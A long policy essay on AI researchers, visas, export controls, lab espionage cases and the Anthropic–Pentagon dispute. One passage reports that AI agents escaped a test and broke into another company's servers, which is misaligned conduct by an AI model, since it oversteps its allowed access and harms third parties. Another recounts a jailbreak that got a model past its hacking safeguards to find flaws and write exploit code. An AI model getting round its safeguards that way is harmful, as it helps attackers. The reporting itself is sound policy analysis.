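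Lost talent only partly explains Russia's weakness in AI. Its imports of the chips needed for AI were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, and its AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital that year, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the economist Aleksei Kiselev puts most of the blame on older problems, such as courts that do not protect successful businesses from powerful officials. An exit ban in 2022 would have kept more engineers in Moscow, but it would not have given them chips or investors. China has far more of both, so the researchers it keeps at home can do much more for its AI industry. Some Russian talent now serves American AI. For example, Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, runs a company in the Netherlands that has a multibillion-dollar contract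 to supply Microsoft with computing power.

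## US limits on foreign AI researchers

China's travel controls apply to its own citizens, who make up nearly all of its AI researchers, but the United States gets most of its leading AI researchers from other countries. The US government has made it harder for some of them to enter, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred an American lab from letting its foreign staff use its newest model without a licence.

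The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that in July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States came from abroad or had studied abroad (cited in Khawam and Schnabel, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Just Security, 2026). In December 2025 about 65 per cent of NeurIPS conference authors at American institutions had a first degree from another country. The two measures differ too much to show whether the foreign share has fallen.

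Many researchers from abroad have become US citizens or permanent residents. Export law does not treat either group as foreign persons, so the rules described below cover fewer people than the 70 per cent figure suggests. The labs do not publish how many of their staff are foreign persons.

### Students, work visas and a $100,000 fee

Foreign researchers often come to American labs through American universities. More than half of the people who completed American doctorates in science and technology between 2015 and 2017 were foreign nationals (Oschinski, 2025). Graduates in these fields can usually work for up to three years on a student visa. After that, most need an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that the employer applies for. Companies enter a lottery for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, but this limit doesn't apply to universities and non-profit research institutes. The last step is a green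 card, which gives permanent residence. Chinese and Indian citizens may wait many years for one.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought in from abroad. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars in fees. A month later the immigration service said the payment did not apply to renewals or to students already in the country who changed to an H-1B. The order was to last 12 months unless the president extended it, and the government could exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest.

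The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued, arguing that the president had no power to impose such a charge. In December 2025 Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ruled for the government. The Chamber appealed. A group of states and a coalition of employers and unions brought separate cases in other courts.

The $100,000 H-1B visa fee is a small burden for a frontier lab. It equals a tenth of one year's pay for a researcher earning $1 million, and the lab can avoid it by hiring people already in the country or by using the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. The fee was a greater burden on universities, which train the labs' future staff, because it is more than most postdoctoral researchers earn in a year and universities had no general exemption.

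The labs also benefit from a change to the lottery, which since early 2026 has given more entries to jobs that pay well for their occupation and region. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that an application at the highest of four wage levels would have about a 61 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 15 per cent at the lowest.

There is no good measurement of the fee's effect on AI researchers, but an earlier restriction offers some guidance. In 2004 the annual limit on H-1Bs for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023) found that multinational companies responded by hiring more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. They added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa they failed to get. An AI lab with an office in London or Zurich can likewise employ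 a researcher there if it can't bring them to the United States.

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's military. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this policy could block 3,000 to 5,000 people a year. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

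The United States had about 266,000 Chinese students in the 2024–25 academic year, according to the Institute of International Education, down more than a quarter from the peak five years before. The institute's survey for autumn 2025 found 17 per cent fewer new international students from all countries than a year earlier. These figures include undergraduates and cover every subject, and the pandemic caused part of the five-year decline.

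### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury secretary, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

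Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

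The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either version to anyone in another country or to any "foreign person", including those inside the United States. The restriction was to last "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

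Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it shut off both versions for everyone. Opening an office abroad, the usual way around a visa refusal, would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign staff wherever they worked.

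Anthropic employees were confused about the government's motives. One asked whether the government wanted the company to exist, according to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*. More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, which has more safeguards, so on paper a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5.

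Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. But he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

### The government's reasons and the company's

Officials described the order as a response to carelessness. One told Lawrence that the company's reaction to the jailbreak had damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Another called export controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading (Politico, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic had also said publicly that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher,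 thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the government's response disproportionate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. These are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, broadly agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system would ask. Anthropic also said that the government had known about the release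 in advance and had approved it.

The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't be sure who was right about the jailbreak. Either way, the argument for including Anthropic's own staff is weak, because a jailbreak lets a user get around safeguards, and many of the people who build a model work with versions that have none. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before the launch. Any foreign persons among them would have lost access to the model they had to repair.

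The order affected these employees because the government issued it under export law, where restrictions depend on a person's nationality. The Commerce Department could control exports but had no simple power to recall a dangerous product.

Some things worked better than they would have in China. Anthropic published its objections the same evening, a customer sued the government, and the affair ended in under three weeks. In China, engineers on the travel list have no public way to challenge it. But Anthropic's foreign staff learned that the US government could cut them off from their work overnight without giving a reason, and might do so again.

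The critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. No published count shows this happening, though the restriction ended after 18 days, which may be too short for any effect to appear in such a count.

### How access to a model became an export

Under US law, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. For example, an employer needs a licence before a Chinese citizen on a work visa can open a controlled chip design at an office in Texas. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

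The rule covers controlled technology and source code. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, found that the way Lutnick applied the rule to Anthropic was new in several respects.

He treated the model itself as the controlled item. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers that a lab could copy onto a disk and send abroad. The letter did not identify any item that someone would need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use.

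Lutnick also treated using the model over the internet as receiving it. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not counted running software on someone else's server as an export, because the user receives the results, not the program. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it did not already have that power.

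The order's geographical reach was also new. One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited deals with the risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia obtaining American technology. That worry had some basis, given what Mythos can do to computer systems. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person in the world, so a British employee needed a licence just as a Russian one did. The customer that sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the department's powers.

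Labs have a related problem even when no such order is in force. Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. If an Indian employee testing an unreleased model asks how to make a nerve agent and the model gives instructions, the lab may have exported weapons data to India. The lab can't know before the test whether the model will give such an answer.

The bureau issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to firms based in China. The rule controls hardware sales, which export law already covered, and does not rely on treating the use of a distant computer as an export.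 It also formally removes the export category for model weights. The law firm's list of changes includes nothing about when foreign employees may use their own lab's models, so the labs' only guidance is Lutnick's withdrawn letter.

### A theft at Google and a charge at OpenAI

People do steal from AI companies. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. During those months he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese start-up and was setting up another himself. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic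 Espionage*, he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing.

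The other case has not reached trial. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that staff found the device behind a television on 30 September, about two days after someone put it there. OpenAI said it had no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

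Prosecutors later alleged that his computer held dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI, and that he had uploaded some to an online storage service (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project (Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*).

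Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he did so or that he was a Saudi agent. On 24 November, a judge who had earlier refused bail allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to a CNBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

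Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020 and Ding since 2021, the year before he began copying files, so neither was a foreign person under export law during the events in question. The June order would not have cut off either man, but it did cut off every British and Canadian employee of Anthropic who had only a work visa.

### Excluding people by nationality

Some people want the government to deny foreigners all access to the most advanced models. Before June, officials had discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel describe. After the OpenAI arrest, Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First called foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat. She argued that a spy can do damage without stealing a model, just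 by learning what a lab is working on and who its partners are (Mint).

A researcher who loses a job because of nationality already knows what a spy could learn there, and can legally take much of it in their head to the next employer.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign persons. Suppose also that one foreign person in 1,000 would commit a serious theft in any given year, a rate that is probably far too high. Excluding all 400 would prevent two thefts in five years, but the lab would lose two-fifths of its research staff. If a tenth of the 400 went to work for a rival country, the rival would gain 40 experienced people. For the exclusion to reduce leakage, each theft would have to reveal as much as 20 of those researchers know.

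A frontier model's weights might be worth that much to a rival, though Google's chip documents probably weren't, because a company that has them still needs to design, manufacture and debug the chips. But only a few employees can copy a lab's weights, and the lab can watch those employees closely without dismissing the rest.

A ban on Chinese citizens alone would remove fewer staff, but it would send away the people Chinese companies most want to hire. It would also have to include permanent residents to cover someone in Ding's position. Researchers would then learn that even a green card, which many of them waited years to get, does not protect them.

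### Vetting people by what they can reach

Khawam and Schnabel prefer to adapt what other industries do. A company that handles controlled technology usually has a technology control plan, which contains written rules on who may see what, how the company protects the technology and how it checks its staff. For AI labs, Khawam and Schnabel propose checks that become stricter as an employee's access becomes more dangerous.

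| What the employee can reach | Proposed checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking | Travel, contacts and business ties in countries of concern |
| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and personal finances, and continuous monitoring |

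Labs would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was not in any existing file. Some Chinese citizens would still need individual licences and would have to stay away from the controlled work while their applications were pending. The regulations on military technology are stricter and set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese citizens, so labs might have to exclude them from certain weapons tests.

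This would mean losing far fewer staff. If the two upper levels in the imaginary lab contained 200 people of all nationalities, and reviewers turned down one in 20, ten people would have to do different work. Most of them could stay at the lab.

The checks could still drive people away if reviewers applied them clumsily. The military technology rules list regular travel to a country of concern and continuing contact with its nationals as warning signs. Nearly every Chinese-born researcher who visits or phones a parent in China shows at least one. Reviewers who treat family ties as evidence of disloyalty would frighten many researchers who have done nothing wrong, which was the worst effect of the China Initiative.

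California law is another obstacle to vetting. Employers there that hire an outside firm to investigate staff must tell them, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report. This could give a suspected spy access to the investigator's findings. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 offers labs government help with vetting, and Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. The employee would then have little chance of correcting a mistake, which is a serious drawback because the agency may have confused them with someone who has the same name.

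The two cases suggest changes to the plan. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign-person employees, but neither Ding nor Alfozan was one, so a lab would do better to vet everyone in a sensitive role, including American citizens. The levels also concern access to models, whereas Ding took documents about chips and data centres. He might have had only the lightest check unless the lab counted those as sensitive too. A review of his travel and business ties could have raised questions, but he hid his Chinese companies from Google and, while he was in China, had an intern use his badge so that he appeared to be in the office.

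Ordinary security might have worked better than restricting foreign researchers. Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, which a company can detect regardless of an employee's nationality. OpenAI staff found the recorder by looking behind a television. Someone who bugs a conference room can learn a lab's plans without access to a model. Better locks and regular searches would therefore protect secrets that no level of vetting covers, without driving researchers away.

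### Making it easier to stay

Several groups have urged the US government to admit more AI researchers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, included attracting "superstar" AI talent in its proposals for the administration's AI plan. Oschinski wanted better visa options for people who start AI companies, and pointed out that universities' easier access to visas keeps some researchers in academia who would rather commercialise their ideas.

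Faster green cards would also remove much of the labs' legal difficulty. Once a Chinese engineer becomes a permanent resident, the deemed-export rule stops applying to them and their employer no longer needs a licence for their work, even though their knowledge, relatives and loyalties have not changed. If the Cato Institute's estimate is right, a shorter queue would also persuade more Chinese graduates to stay.

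Faster green cards would also remove a safeguard, since export law would no longer require anyone to consider whether the recipients should see sensitive technology. That loss matters less if labs vet staff by role, so the two changes are better introduced together. Hiring more researchers would add people who might steal something, but a few hundred more should not change the risk much at a company that already employs thousands.

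The administration has shown little interest in this option. At an event in July 2025, someone asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Kratsios talked mostly about electricians and other workers who build data centres. Near the end he agreed that attracting top scientists was valuable, but proposed no change to the visa rules.

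## Whether democratic states can staff their own AI programmes

A democratic government normally cannot order civilian researchers to work for it, so it has to hire them or buy what private labs make. The people who do the work can protest or resign. If enough of them did, the country's armed forces might end up with worse AI than those of an authoritarian rival, whose engineers risk much more by objecting. But the right to refuse may also help attract researchers to democracies.

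### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Google helped build software to recognise objects in the footage, as part of a process for choosing targets. When employees learned of the contract in 2018, roughly 4,000 signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google's managers first defended the work, then decided not to renew the contract. The company also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

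The protest affected Google more than the Pentagon. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Staff at one company could stay out of the project, but they could not stop it while other capable companies were willing to do it.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its public principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that gave global competition for AI leadership as the reason. On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked the chief executive to refuse. Their letter eventually collected about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as in 2018, although Google had roughly doubled in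 size since then.

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why staff now have less influence. Layoffs have weakened their bargaining position. After Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise. Competitors had also accepted similar terms, so managers could argue that refusing would harm the business.

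The first of these reasons should matter less to leading researchers, because every lab wants to hire them. But even these researchers did not stop the agreement. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent it.

### What AI workers think of defence work

The protesters may not have been typical of AI workers. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of AI professionals in American industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing if the purpose was humanitarian.

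In 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents had little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. Most objections therefore seem to concern particular uses, and a government that accepts some limits could probably recruit many more people than one that accepts none.

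Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the large general-purpose models that followed it. In 2018 a Google engineer who disliked Maven could ask to work on something else, but anyone who improves Gemini today improves it for both schoolchildren and classified military networks. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that people could now use those improvements to cause harm, without enough oversight. An employee who objects has little choice but to leave, so the mild opposition recorded in the surveys could now lead to more resignations.

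### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. According to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Military and intelligence staff used its model, Claude, for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. But the company would not allow two uses:

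1. Mass surveillance of people inside the United States. Government agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.
2. Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models too unreliable. Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable, and the department did not accept.

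The Pentagon insisted on the right to "any lawful use". It threatened to stop using Claude and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

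The government also had a reasonable argument, which was that voters can remove the politicians who control the armed forces but not a company's executives. Commanders who plan an operation around a model also need to know that it will not refuse a task halfway through. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power. Amodei agreed that military decisions belonged to the government, but the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may decide in advance what it will not sell.

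Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed at the end of February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours of the talks failing, OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

OpenAI now says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for keeping. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so nobody outside can check how firm the limits are. Google's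 agreement looks weaker. It says the military "should not" use Gemini for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that nothing in the agreement binds the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

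In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists three grounds for the ruling: the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against its criticism, it had given the company no notice or hearing, and Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law he used. The government's technical justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. It assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later dropped. Lin also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she did not require the government to buy from Anthropic (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

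The other designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though other agencies may still buy it.

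On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November.

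Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. An American lab can refuse the government, take it to court and sometimes win, but a smaller company might go out of business before the case is decided. The Pentagon lost access to one of the best models available, but it could buy from other companies. On 1 May it announced agreements for classified networks with eight of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A government that can buy from several labs needs to persuade only the managers of one good company, even if many researchers in the country object.

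### How researchers at other labs responded

An unusual number of employees at competing labs sided with Anthropic. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their employers to refuse the same two uses. Most of the early signatures came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's competitiveness in AI.

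Two senior employees left OpenAI in the same week, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran its robotics hardware, said she was leaving over the Pentagon contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic. He praised its values but also mentioned its talent, former colleagues he trusted and a wish to do research himself again.

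Google also lost staff over its military contracts. A director left in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had left or were about to. An appeal to American patriotism is unlikely to persuade DeepMind's staff in London, many of whom are not American.

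No published figures measure the dispute's effect on hiring or departures. Zeki's figures on people who left DeepMind for Anthropic cover the relevant months but do not include their reasons for leaving. Anthropic was already winning the competition for staff before the dispute. Fortune reports that in 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the figure was almost 11 times. Amodei has said that Anthropic lost only two people to Meta's recruiting drive that summer, without raising pay, while OpenAI lost several dozen. OpenAI had more people to lose in both comparisons.

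The dispute over the Pentagon's terms may have made Anthropic more attractive to researchers without changing the number who work in the United States. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic on principle still works for an American lab. If no lab had refused the terms, that person might have left the field or the country. Companies' right to refuse may therefore help a democracy keep researchers who object to military work, even though it makes the military's work harder.

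### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private employers also limit dissent. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers.

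Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. The three fired researchers said in a public letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI replied that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the company tolerates honest mistakes.

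OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. A safety researcher who sends an outside evaluator details of a model's failures may help prevent an accident and also reveal how the lab builds its models. Labs need some rules about what staff can share, and staff will trust the rules less if the company alone decides who has broken them.

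The free speech right that helped Anthropic in San Francisco would probably not help the three researchers, because the US Constitution restrains the government, not private employers. They could still publish their complaint, speak to journalists and look for work at a competitor, whereas going public at DeepSeek would be far riskier.

### The case for a single national project

The US government could also develop frontier AI itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines the most extreme version, in which the government brings all work on AGI into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. The government might not need to nationalise any company, because the Defense Production Act might let it make labs accept its contracts and control who gets large amounts of computing power, which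 would in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

American labs now spend much of their effort discovering what competitors already know, and their best researchers rarely work together. A single project could pool those researchers and the labs' chips. It could also be more secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

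The project would also end the race among American companies. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much that might help. Suppose four American labs and one Chinese lab know one another's capabilities, the maximum capability is 1, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's success half as much as its own. The average chance of disaster is then 67 per cent. If the American labs merge, two teams remain and the chance falls to 42 per cent. But a government project could look like a weapons programme to China. If it raised enmity to 1, the chance would go back up to 67 per cent.

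This calculation assumes that the merged project is no more capable than a typical lab. If it were much more capable, it would have a longer lead and could be more careful. Its capability would depend on who was able and willing to join.

### Who could work on it

A secret government project would need staff with security clearances, which, with rare exceptions, only US citizens can get. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify applicants or discourage them from applying, which matters when recruiting from Silicon Valley. Even the government's faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, by which time a frontier model can be out of date.

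Citizenship requirements are the largest obstacle to staffing these programmes. US export law treats permanent residents much like citizens, but clearance rules do not, so a Chinese-born engineer with a green card can work on any model at Anthropic and still be ineligible for a classified project. The Manhattan Project was more flexible and employed recent refugees and a British team.

Suppose the leading labs employ 1,000 researchers in total and half are citizens. If four-fifths of those 500 are willing to work for the government, and nine in ten of the willing get a clearance, a government project to pool the country's talent would have 360 researchers. Each would have to achieve almost 2.8 times as much as before to match the 1,000. Better sharing of ideas and compute would make up part of the difference, and perhaps most of it if compute is the main constraint on research. Nobody knows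 the real proportions, but the project could easily start without most of the labs' researchers.

If private labs could go on training frontier models, many of the other 640 would stay there, and the project would have to compete with their employers. If the government had taken control of the necessary chips, they could do frontier work only by going abroad, taking their tacit knowledge with them.

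Pay is easier to fix. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading researchers earn. But paying 500 researchers $5 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than a fifth of the Pentagon's AI budget, which IBTimes UK puts at $13.4 billion for the fiscal year. Congress could allow such salaries, though each would be more than 12 times the president's. The government could also avoid the federal scale by having a contractor employ the staff, as it does at Los Alamos.

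Company shares are a harder problem. Federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments, and almost everything a national AI project did would affect the value of OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher might have to sell shares worth many times the government salary before starting. Few people would do that for a job lasting a year or two. Rules on work after leaving government could also make it harder to return to industry.

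Sauermann and Roach's survey suggests that losing the right to publish would deter some researchers but hardly trouble others. Frontier labs already publish little about their best models, so their current staff have mostly accepted this loss. A classified project would also limit what researchers could tell colleagues on other teams, which could slow the exchange of ideas that bringing them together was supposed to encourage.

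### Dissent inside a government project

Researchers at private labs can resign and join a competitor. If the United States had a single national project, they would have no American competitor to join, and staff who revealed classified information could go to prison. People who care about safety would have good reason to ask what they could do if they thought the project was becoming dangerous.

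Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for technical staff who object. A representative would argue their case so they could remain anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Existing law protects some whistleblowers who report a "substantial and specific danger", and she suggests extending that protection to people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

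These protections would also help with recruitment, but only if the government respects them. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic gives researchers reason to doubt that it will, and the court rulings show that they might have to wait months for a judge to intervene.

### A partnership or an allied project

In a public-private project, the labs would remain the employers while the government helped guard their data centres and vet the people with the most sensitive access. Staff would keep their pay and shares, and foreign researchers could continue most of their present work. However, the labs would still race one another, and the government would still depend on companies that could refuse its terms.

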